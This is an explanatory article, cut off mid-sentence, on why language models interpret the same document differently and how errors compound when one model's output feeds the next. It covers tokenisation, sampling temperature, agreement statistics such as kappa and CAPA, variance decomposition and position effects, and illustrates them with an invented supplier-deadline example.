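# Why AI models read the same text differently, and how errors build up when one model's output feeds the next

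## Texts, readings and chains of models

Companies and public bodies use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to pull dates out of contracts, sort complaints, summarise reports and turn policies into instructions. Two models given the same document can produce different readings of it. A model's reading is how it interprets the text, as shown by the label, summary, answer or action it produces. One model's output is often another model's input, so a reading may pass through several models before a person acts on it.

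An invented example contains both situations. A parts supplier sends a manufacturer a notice about a change in its order schedule. The notice is dated 2 March, arrives on 6 March, and includes the sentence "Revised figures are due within 30 days of notification unless otherwise agreed." The manufacturer's software gives the notice to two models and requests the deadline. One model counts from the date on the notice and returns 1 April, while the other counts from the day of arrival and returns 5 April. The software passes 1 April to a summarising model, which writes that the supplier requires revised figures by that date. A drafting model turns the summary into an instruction for the planning team to send final figures by 1 April because the supplier will not accept late ones. The supplier never wrote that it would refuse late figures. The exception for other agreements was also lost, at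 the extraction step, when the software passed on only a date.

### How a language model produces a reading

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens before training begins, and a separate program, the tokenizer, translates between text and tokens. The model then relates the tokens to one another, mostly through an operation called attention, which scores how relevant each token is to the others and uses the scores to combine their information. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) gives the example of the word "bank", where a nearby "river" helps distinguish a riverbank from a bank that handles payments.

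The result of all this computation is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become a probability distribution over what comes next. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, sets out the standard rule, in which the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, which is sampling, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

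Suppose a model has written "The deadline is" and has only two possible continuations, "1 April" with a score of 2 and "5 April" with a score of 1 (treating each date as a single token). At a temperature of 1, the model returns 1 April in 73% of runs. The share is 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A user who sets the temperature to zero should get the same date on each run, but won't learn how close the other date's score was. The chosen date then becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, including any justification that follows.

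A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change while it generates text. Within-model variation is the difference between repeated runs of one model, or between its answers to reworded prompts. Between-model variation is the difference between the answers that different models give to the same text and prompt.

Models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error. The resulting model is fluent but awkward to use. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that it may respond to a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training data. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions, typically using example answers and human rankings of competing answers. This phase also affects how closely a model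 keeps to a document. Türkoğlu recounts an early comparison by OpenAI researchers on summarising and question-answering tasks, in which GPT-3 added information absent from the supplied text 41% of the time. InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by post-training GPT-3, did so 21% of the time.

The researchers called those additions hallucinations, a word with several competing definitions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the word means little until someone specifies the reference that decides what is true. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model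 replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true in the real world but contradicts the passage.

Under their definition, a claim that the reference can neither confirm nor refute is not a hallucination. Summarisation researchers have traditionally used a stricter convention, which counts any content that the source contradicts or does not support, even if it is true. The notice neither supports nor contradicts the drafting model's warning about late figures, so the warning is a hallucination only under the stricter convention. That convention seems more useful for work on documents, because the planning team will act on the warning either way.

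Not all published rates follow it. *HalluScore* (2026), for example, also counts a misinterpreted question as a hallucination. Hallucinations have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). But all of these definitions apply to the claims an output makes, so an output that drops an exception may not count as a hallucination under any of them.

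### Architecture and the whole model

Architecture is the design of the neural network, meaning the kinds of layer it has and how they connect. It does not include training data, post-training or settings such as temperature. InstructGPT added unsupported material half as often as GPT-3, but the two models have the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference.

Most current models with public designs are transformers, networks that rely on attention. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the machine-learning writer Raschka counts the mechanisms in a gallery of 138 model designs and finds only one, xLSTM 7B, without any self-attention. Some others combine attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token, whereas attention gives direct access to earlier tokens. In 23 designs, attention layers alternate with linear-attention or related recurrent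 layers, and 9 designs, including xLSTM 7B, use recurrent layers of another type. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated April 2026), Raschka notes that recent models are still similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

A study of "different architectures" therefore usually compares whole models, which also differ in many other ways. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measures how far models' next-token distributions depart from randomness. It finds a value for the recurrent model Mamba2 about twice that of three transformer families, and attributes the difference to architecture. But the Mamba2 model it tested also had fewer parameters than any transformer in the main comparison. Training data can also confound such comparisons. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares its own hybrid model with two others, one trained on twice as much text and the other on two and a half times as much.

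Cleaner comparisons find modest effects. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares two models from the Allen Institute for AI, the transformer Olmo 3 7B and the hybrid Olmo Hybrid 7B, which match closely in tokenizer, data and training recipe. Both models were given the same passages, and the paper compares the probability each assigned to the word that came next. The hybrid's probability was about 4% higher for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 2% higher for function words, but this advantage nearly disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase. The transformer was better at predicting closing brackets.

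Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer and two recurrent architectures on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 of 4,000 training steps, the log-probabilities that the models assigned to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or above, both between architectures and between training runs of the same architecture.

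Neither experiment asked a model to interpret a document, and the models in the second had only 130 to 169 million parameters. Architecture could still affect how models read a text. But when two commercial models disagree about a deadline, the disagreement alone is no reason to blame architecture rather than the many other differences between them.

### When a difference is an error

Suppose another model had answered 30 March because it took "within 30 days" to mean by the thirtieth of the month. Counting 30 days from either the date on the notice or the date it arrived gives a different answer. This part of the sentence has a correct reading, and anyone with the notice can show that the model missed it.

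The clash between 1 April and 5 April is different, because "notification" can mean either the sending of a notice or its arrival, and the sentence doesn't show which is meant. This is ambiguity in the narrow sense, in which a term has several discrete meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the word more broadly to include vagueness, but explains how the two differ. A vague term has one meaning with a blurred edge. For example, no particular height makes a person "tall". "Unless otherwise agreed" is vague in this way. A signed amendment is an agreement, but a remark on the telephone that mid-April should be fine may or may not be one.

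Texts can also omit information. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) examines technical standards that permit a message but do not determine how the receiver should handle it, even though each statement in the standard may be correct. The supplier's sentence omits what happens to late figures, and the drafting model made up the missing information.

Rules outside the text can settle what the text leaves open. Under the Principles of International Commercial Contracts, published by the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT (2016), a notice takes effect when it reaches the person it is meant for. If the supplier's contract adopts those Principles, the period most naturally starts on 6 March, and 1 April becomes hard to defend. Outside rules can also reverse the ordinary sense of a phrase. Adams notes in *Within 30 Days Prior To* that when a lease lets a tenant renew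 "within X days prior to" its expiry, California courts take the phrase to mean at least X days before. A model that gave the final X days as the renewal period would be following ordinary English but misreading the lease under California law. The same output can therefore be defensible or mistaken depending on which rules apply, and it is fair to fault a model for missing a rule only if it had information showing that the rule applied.

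People also disagree about such texts. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats multiple plausible interpretations as a major source of disagreement among annotators who judge whether one sentence follows from another. Pastor and Oostdijk's *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) uses 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators had judged whether each tweet left part of its argument unstated. Scored against the majority verdict, every fine-tuned model levelled off at about 0.67 out of 1, regardless of the amount of data. A model that predicted the distribution of the five votes captured the disagreement better and did no worse on the majority verdict. When annotators split three to two on a tweet, a model's agreement with the minority is weak evidence that it misread the tweet.

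A defensible answer can still mislead if it hides other defensible answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, and so bypasses the people who would otherwise have debated the meaning. They accept that models often have to choose in order to be useful. But readers can't tell from the output alone whether the model made a choice. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the interpretations an input permits from those a particular model can reach, and a model that answers only "5 April" may have been unable to produce the other date. Incentives probably also encourage models to give a single answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. By the same logic, it scores better by giving a date than by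 saying that the notice leaves the starting day open.

Sometimes a clear text comes with an unclear request. "Summarise this notice" doesn't specify a length or an audience, and one good summary might start with the deadline and another with the new order schedule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes such tasks as subjective, meaning that success depends partly on preference.

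Even a request to find false answers can leave unclear which standard to apply. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three models for factual correctness, then compared those labels with the verdicts of other models acting as judges. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the short reference answer passes a test of correctness but fails a strict test of faithfulness to the reference. When the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions to ask for correctness instead of faithfulness, the verdicts on the same answers agreed more closely with the human labels for most pairings of judge and answering model.

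An output is an error only if it breaks some standard. The notice rules out 30 March, so that answer is an error, but it doesn't settle the choice between 1 April and 5 April. Rival summaries have no standard to meet until whoever set the task states one. A raw count of disagreements between models mixes all of these cases, and agreement statistics alone cannot separate them.

### Chains, handoffs and delegation

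A chain is a series of processing steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. A handoff is the point where one model's output becomes another's input. In the supplier case, the extracted date goes to the summarising model and the summary goes to the drafting model. At both handoffs, the receiving model has to interpret what another model wrote without having the notice to check it against. The date 1 April remains a defensible reading at every step, but the instruction as a whole does not, because it adds a refusal the supplier never made and leaves out the supplier's exception.

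For Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, delegation includes the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. A model that only writes a summary can be part of a chain without any delegation in this sense. If the manufacturer also lets the drafting model send the figures to the supplier and commit the manufacturer to them, it has delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes agents that pass parts of their authority on to other agents, and includes a form of delegation that stops at a fixed number of links.

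Tomašev and colleagues worry about longer chains because of the "zone of indifference", organisation theorists' term for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current models comply with nearly any request that does not trip a safety rule, so a slight mismatch of intent between A and B can pass to C unchallenged. The argument is an analogy with human organisations and is not backed by measurements, but it fits the supplier case well. A summary that gives 1 April as the deadline is clear and harmless, so nothing in it would prompt the drafting model to query the date.

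The first question is why models interpret the same text differently. The cause may lie in their training, their settings or the text itself. The second is what happens when each model works from the previous model's output, including how quickly small error rates compound and whether a later model corrects an earlier mistake or rewrites it so smoothly that nobody looks for it.

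## Measuring how far two readings differ

Disagreement is easiest to measure when each reading is a label from a fixed list. Suppose models A and B label the same 100 contract clauses "binding" or "not binding". They agree on 85 clauses, 80 "binding" and 5 "not binding", so raw agreement is 85%. Of the other 15, only A labels 8 "binding" and only B labels 7 "binding".

That is less impressive than it sounds, because both models label almost everything binding: A does so for 88 clauses and B for 87. If they handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would answer "binding" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of clauses and "not" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. Chance agreement is therefore about 78%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the models fill:

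κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is observed agreement and C is chance agreement. Here κ = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the models had instead agreed on 45 binding clauses and 40 non-binding ones, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa 0.70.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. By this rule, one of these pairs is acceptable and the other is not, though each pair disagrees on 15 clauses. Kappa also becomes erratic when one label is much more common than the other. If two models agree that 90 clauses are binding and disagree on another ten, with each model calling five of those ten binding, their kappa is −0.05. A low kappa on such a sample may only mean that it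 had too few non-binding clauses to show whether the models can recognise one. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

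Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two models. For each clause, it takes the share of pairs of models that agree:

P = Σ n(j) × (n(j) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)),

where n is the number of models and n(j) is the number that chose label j. If two of three models answer "binding", one pair in three agrees and P is 1/3. The average of P over all clauses replaces A in the kappa formula, and C becomes the sum of the squared shares of each label in the pooled answers.

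Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. *MentalMARBERT* (2026) gives it as

α = 1 − D(observed) / D(expected),

where D(expected) is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha tolerates missing labels and can weight disagreements by size, so that 1 April against 5 April counts for less than 1 April against 1 June. On the 100 clauses all three coefficients fall between 0.31 and 0.32. They can diverge on other data, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against comparing scores across metrics that rest on different assumptions.

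### Agreement on wrong answers

None of these coefficients uses an answer key. Two good models will often agree because both are right, and that agreement doesn't show whether one would catch the other's mistakes.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of questions, and they occasionally pick the same wrong option. If the correct options are spread evenly over the four positions, chance agreement based on label frequencies is 25%, and kappa is about 0.75. A reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the models process the questions similarly.

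*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of questions both models got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer. If models chose at random among the wrong options, they would match at a rate of 1/(k − 1) on questions with k options, which is 1/3 for four options and 1/9 for ten. For a set of questions with mixed numbers of options, the baseline is the average of these rates. Real models match far more often than the baseline, with a mean of 60% on one collection where the baseline was 1/3.

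The measure doesn't work for the binding clauses, because with only two labels, two wrong answers always match. It is also noisy for accurate models, which rarely get the same item wrong. The baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but for the supplier's deadline, 30 March is a much more likely mistake than 12 August. Two unrelated models could both make it, so a rate above the baseline doesn't show why their mistakes match.

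Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and correct for accuracy. They start from an older measure, error consistency, which uses the kappa formula but sets A to the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. C is then the share that their accuracies alone would produce. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), does not. In CAPA, A is the probability that an answer drawn from one model matches an answer drawn from the other, averaged over questions. For questions with k options,

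C = a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

where a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option.

An invented test shows how far the measures can diverge. Two models read 100 notices and choose one of four possible deadlines for each. Both are right on 85 notices, model A alone on 4, and model B alone on 3. Both are wrong on the other 8, and they choose the same wrong deadline on 6 of those. The kappa figure is based on the assumption that each model spreads its answers evenly over the four options.

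| Measure | Value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 91% | Depends on the labels |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 75% | 33% |
| Error consistency | 0.66 | 0 |
| CAPA | 0.58 | 0 |

CAPA is lower than error consistency because of the two notices on which the models made different mistakes. It is probably the best measure for comparing two models' errors, but because it works with probabilities, it counts a model's own uncertainty as disagreement. If two copies of one model gave the correct one of two options a probability of 73% on every question, their CAPA would be 0, since separate random draws from them would match no more often than draws from unrelated models. Researchers can avoid this by giving the chosen answer a probability of 1, as Goel and colleagues allow when a model's probabilities are unavailable, but this loses the distinction between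 a confident answer and a near tie.

### Comparing free text

A program can parse two files with a fixed structure, such as spreadsheets, and compare them part by part. Summaries and explanations have no fixed parts, so every measure of how far two of them differ depends on a rule for when two pieces of text count as the same.

The simplest rule is exact matching. If two models each list the themes of a document, the Jaccard similarity of the lists is the number of themes they share divided by the number of distinct themes across both. Suppose one model tags the supplier's notice "deadline", "revised figures" and "exception", and another tags it "due date", "revised figures" and "exception". They share two of four distinct tags, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, although the lists mean the same thing. If both had written "deadline", they would score 1, even if one meant 1 April and the other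 5 April. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) compared models' themes for public comments on a US food-assistance rule, and acknowledged that low overlap between raw labels may partly reflect vocabulary.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its documents over themes:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of documents under theme c. Four equally common themes give ln 4, about 1.39, and a single theme gives 0. A model that splits one theme into "cost" and "price" raises its entropy without finding anything new. Entropy can also miss complete disagreement. If one model files the first fifty comments under "cost" and the rest under "access", and another does the reverse, their entropies are identical and they disagree about every comment.

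Embeddings can be used to compare the meaning of texts even when their wording differs. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, placing texts it treats as similar close together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists. "Payment is due on 1 April" and "the money must arrive by the first of April" should score high. But two summaries that differ only in the word "not" may also score high, because they share a topic and nearly all their words.

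*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) used both kinds of comparison. Seven models were given the transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. Each model scored the text on measures such as sentiment and political risk and justified every score. Across the measures, the average word overlap between models' justifications ranged from 0.15 to 0.31, and the average cosine similarity from 0.41 to 0.73. Paraphrase accounts for some of the gap. Similar reasoning did not guarantee similar scores. For a call by the retailer Best Buy, one model cited management's discussion of tariffs and scored political risk at 0.75, while another noted the same discussion but scored the risk at 0 because it did not count tariffs as political risk.

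Semantic entropy comes from research on model uncertainty. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as collecting several outputs for one input, grouping those with equivalent meanings, and taking the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten runs produce "1 April", "April 1st" and "the first of April" twice each, and "5 April" four times. Treating every wording as different gives an entropy of 1.33. Grouping by meaning leaves two answers, in a ratio of six to four, and an entropy of 0.67. The result therefore depends on the grouping rule. A loose rule might merge "within 30 days" with "within 30 days unless otherwise agreed" and hide a lost exception, while a strict one might separate "by 1 April" from "no later than 1 April".

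A later version replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity, which leads to the same calculation as the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed their measure as an effective number of distinct items. It starts from a table K of the similarities between n outputs, in which every output has a similarity of 1 with itself. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

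where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n, numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variety in the collection divides among independent directions. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives 0.9 and 0.1, and so a score of exp(0.325), or 1.38 effective outputs. Identical outputs score 1 and completely dissimilar ones score 2.

The Vendi Score adds no information beyond s when there are only two outputs, but it is useful for larger collections. If a collection grows from four equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of output to eight, its Vendi Score doubles from 4 to 8, while the average dissimilarity rises only from 0.75 to 0.875. Adding exact duplicates doesn't change the score as long as the proportions stay the same. Vega-Barbas and colleagues, for example, used the score to express the variety among sixteen models' readings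 of clinical cases as 1.69 effective readings.

Any fault in the similarities carries over to the score. Two long summaries that differ only in the deadline might have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which gives a Vendi Score of 1.12, even though the planning team can't meet both dates with one plan. The choice of formula also matters. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they varied the number of topics, the balance between them or the distance between them. The most popular measure, mean pairwise distance, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and Graph Entropy did best overall. Each collection had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for a handful of readings.

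When misreading a document would have consequences, it seems safer to extract the important claims from each reading, such as the date, the duty and the exceptions, and compare them as labels. Embedding scores are better suited to finding which of many documents need this closer comparison.

### Splitting the variation among its sources

Any of these measures can show that two outputs differ. To find how much of the difference comes from the model, the prompt, the document or chance, a researcher has to vary each of them and apply an analysis of variance, which divides the total variation in a score among these sources.

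Suppose two models score how strict two documents are, from 0 to 10. Model A gives them 2 and 6, and model B gives them 4 and 8. B scores each document two points higher than A does, which is a model effect, and both models score the second document four points higher than the first, which is a document effect. If B had instead given 6 and 2, the two models would have the same average score, and so would the two documents. All the variation would then be interaction, meaning that the difference between the models' scores depends on the document. Interaction is often the most relevant part for studying how models interpret texts, and comparing averages misses it.

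| Source of variation | What the design needs |
|---|---|
| Repeated run | Several runs with the model, prompt and document fixed |
| Prompt wording | Several wordings of the same request, each given to every model |
| Model | Several models, all with the same documents and prompts |
| Document | Many documents, each read by every model |
| Interaction | Every combination of the sources involved, with repeated runs |

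Few studies compare models, prompts and repeated runs together. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 100 times on each of 10 prompts, all asking for uses of a plastic bottle. Model choice accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, the interaction between them for 12% and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance and repeated runs for 34%. With one run per prompt, the researchers could not have distinguished an effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove this variation, because the way hardware batches and orders calculations can still change an output.

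Boustanifar and Mansouri scored many transcripts, but with only one prompt per measure and one run. On average, 34% of the variance in their scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, and 33% came from some models scoring higher than others throughout. The remaining 32% combined model-by-transcript interaction with run-to-run noise, which can't be separated with a single run. The transcripts' share varied widely between measures. It was 74% for sentiment and 13% for integrity.

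In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times under each of 12 task designs. The definitions stayed the same, but the arrangement of the task changed, such as whether tweets came singly or in batches of six. Median Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design, while median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between designs, so repeating only one design would not have shown how much the labels depended on it. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53% across combinations of model and design.

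The size of each share also depends on whether the researcher cares about single readings or an average. In Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the variance of an average score, leaving out interactions, is roughly

V(document)/D + V(prompt)/P + V(model)/M + V(run)/(D × P × M × R),

for D documents, P prompt wordings, M models and R runs of each combination. Adding documents shrinks the document and run terms but leaves the prompt and model terms untouched, so a huge sample scored by one model with one prompt can give a precise-looking answer that another model would not reproduce. When Messing applied the full version to three models judging the safety of 141 responses, differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 44% of the variance of the average, and judge-by-response interaction another 17%. Repeated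 runs contributed under 0.5%, although they varied a good deal on individual responses.

Prompt wording also contributed under 0.5%, compared with the 36% that Haase and colleagues found for originality. The two studies used different tasks and different kinds of prompts. Messing included only variants that kept the task and answer format the same, whereas Haase and colleagues included prompts that gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas. A "prompt effect" can therefore mean sensitivity to trivial rewording or a sensible response to a different request. Writing separate rewordings for each test item raises another problem, and *Brittlebench* (2026), which does this, treats its prompt share as an upper bound.

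### When no answer is uniquely correct

Error-based measures need an answer key, and some texts don't have one. People who label text for machine learning have long faced this problem, and they usually took a majority vote and treated the minority labels as mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumes a single truth. Labels can also vary because people disagree, the judgement is subjective, or several answers are plausible.

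*The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) summarises a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked annotators to rate on a scale how strongly one sentence follows from another. The examples came from five datasets with high reported agreement, but annotators still disagreed on some of them because they interpreted the situation differently.

Perspectivism, the approach that grew out of such findings, keeps every annotator's answer and treats the spread as information about the text. This changes how researchers score a model. If five annotators split three to two in favor of calling a clause binding, a model that gives "binding" a probability of 60% matches the split exactly, while one that gives it 95% matches only the majority. Pastor and Oostdijk also check whether a model's errors occur on labels that were unusual for the annotator who gave them,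 which helps distinguish the model's misreadings from odd labels.

Najera and colleagues extend the idea to models and use disagreement among them to direct human reviewers to comments that may contain several arguments. This would work well for the supplier's notice, because if the models' answers were split between 1 April and 5 April, reviewers would know to check the word "notification".

But disagreement can also be noise that carries no information about the text. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* describes annotators who disagreed on items that usually had only one correct label, because they found it hard to imagine an alternative scenario. Boustanifar and Mansouri asked their seven models to count the specific items in each transcript, such as names, dates and sums of money, and divide by the number of words. Of the thirteen measures, this was the most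 precisely defined, yet the models agreed on it least, with an average rank correlation of 0.23. One reason was that the models miscounted the words, giving totals from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double. Using the true counts raised the correlation to 0.47.

They also tested the perspectivist idea more directly. If models disagree because a transcript is ambiguous, analysts and investors should disagree about it too. But disagreement among the models had no significant relationship with the spread or error of analysts' later forecasts, or with three measures of market activity around the call. The test is still indirect, because analysts have other sources and may reach similar forecasts from an ambiguous call. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that disagreement among models indicates ambiguity. Vega-Barbas and colleagues also found that models did not diverge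 more on clinical cases written to be open to interpretation.

Repeating the runs and rewording the prompt will expose disagreement that comes from chance or phrasing. A split that persists may still come from a model's habits, as with the two definitions of political risk in the Best Buy call. It is therefore more useful to compare the models with people who read the same document. If contract lawyers also divide between 1 April and 5 April, the models' split is good evidence that the notice is ambiguous. If the lawyers all choose 5 April, the split more likely comes from the model that chose 1 April.

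## What makes models read differently

Suppose the contract lawyers all choose 5 April and one model keeps returning 1 April. The difference could arise at any step, from splitting the notice into tokens to choosing each word of the answer.

### Tokenisation

Two tokenizers can split the same characters differently. Some group digits in threes, so that 2026 becomes "202" and "6", while others give every digit its own token.

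To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, the same mix of training text and matching starting weights, but different tokenizers. They asked the models easy questions in five languages, first clean and then with damage common in real text, such as typing errors, scanning errors and missing accents. The damage cut accuracy by 17% on average in the most robust model and by 27% in the least robust. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles, did the most harm, cutting accuracy by 53% on average. The model with the XGLM tokenizer, which converts these characters to ordinary ones, lost only 11%.

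Each model trained on the same number of tokens, so some processed over four times as much raw text as others. Retraining four models on equal amounts of text showed that this disparity did not explain the differences in robustness. Model size also made little difference. With one tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at a billion parameters and 22% at seven billion.

Tokenisation also affects clean text. The usual algorithms build a vocabulary by adding word pieces one at a time until it reaches a fixed size, so the last pieces added closely resemble the first ones left out. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared pieces on either side of this cutoff. In models with 850 million parameters, giving a string its own token made it about 2.7 times as probable as splitting it in two. In small models the factor reached 17. A perfect model would show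 no difference, since the characters are the same. For a clean notice in English, the effect probably matters only when two readings are already close in probability.

### Position and length

A token's influence on the result can depend on its position in the input. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and moved that document among five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier models were known for losing information in the middle of a long input. In English, this problem was mostly absent in the larger models here, but DeepSeek-V4's accuracy varied by 6.2 points in Arabic.

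The same researchers also changed the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on the position, while DeepSeek-V4's varied by 2.2. A model can therefore be consistent for one combination of task and language and inconsistent for another. Extended reasoning before answering reduced the effect of position in DeepSeek-V3.2.

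Length has a larger effect. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 tokens to a million. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. Some of this loss came from missing text rather than misreading, because the test software cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit. The models were then no longer working from the same text. The loss also varied by task. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for finding information but was still 98 for learning from examples in its input.

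Long inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when it finds everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put a problem first, then filler, then the question. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without the filler. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank spaces. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes something similar in a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. A few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened its written reasoning by 18% on average, and longer prompts shortened it by half. In a related test, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. A model may therefore read a notice less carefully at the end of a long email thread than on its own, especially if it has to work out the deadline.

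### What training leaves in the weights

A model's predictions reflect the statistics of its pretraining text. Michaelov and colleagues found that three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models assigned to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. They counted the first two in each model's own training data. A model that has mostly seen "notification" in contracts where it means receipt should therefore lean towards 5 April, though nobody has tested this on the supplier's sentence.

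Experiments that change only the training data support the view that it affects how a model reads. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) varied the composition of the training text and found that it determined which phases a model went through in learning to compare entities, and when. In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to the training text of a 310-million-parameter model changed how it related English concepts to one another. This change was larger than the change from retraining on English alone with a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. But the experiment measured the model's internal representations, and the difference may not affect its answers.

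The clearest risk for document work comes when the text contradicts what the model learned. Suppose the supplier's usual terms, widely published online, allow 45 days, and this notice allows 30. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers replaced correct answers in passages with incorrect ones. Seven models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. The newer paper argues that such rates depend heavily on the set-up. If the model receives a document and then answers, the document's coherence and assertiveness matter most. If the model commits to its own answer before seeing the document, the outcome depends more on how strongly and how often it was exposed to the fact in training.

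*Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts did substantial damage on tasks that need a lot of outside knowledge but had little effect on tasks that need little. Copying "30 days" out of the notice should therefore be fairly safe, but asking whether 30 days is unusually strict makes the model more likely to draw on outside knowledge.

Post-training changes which of the available answers a model prefers. In a common method, developers train a separate scoring model to predict which answers human raters will like. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is

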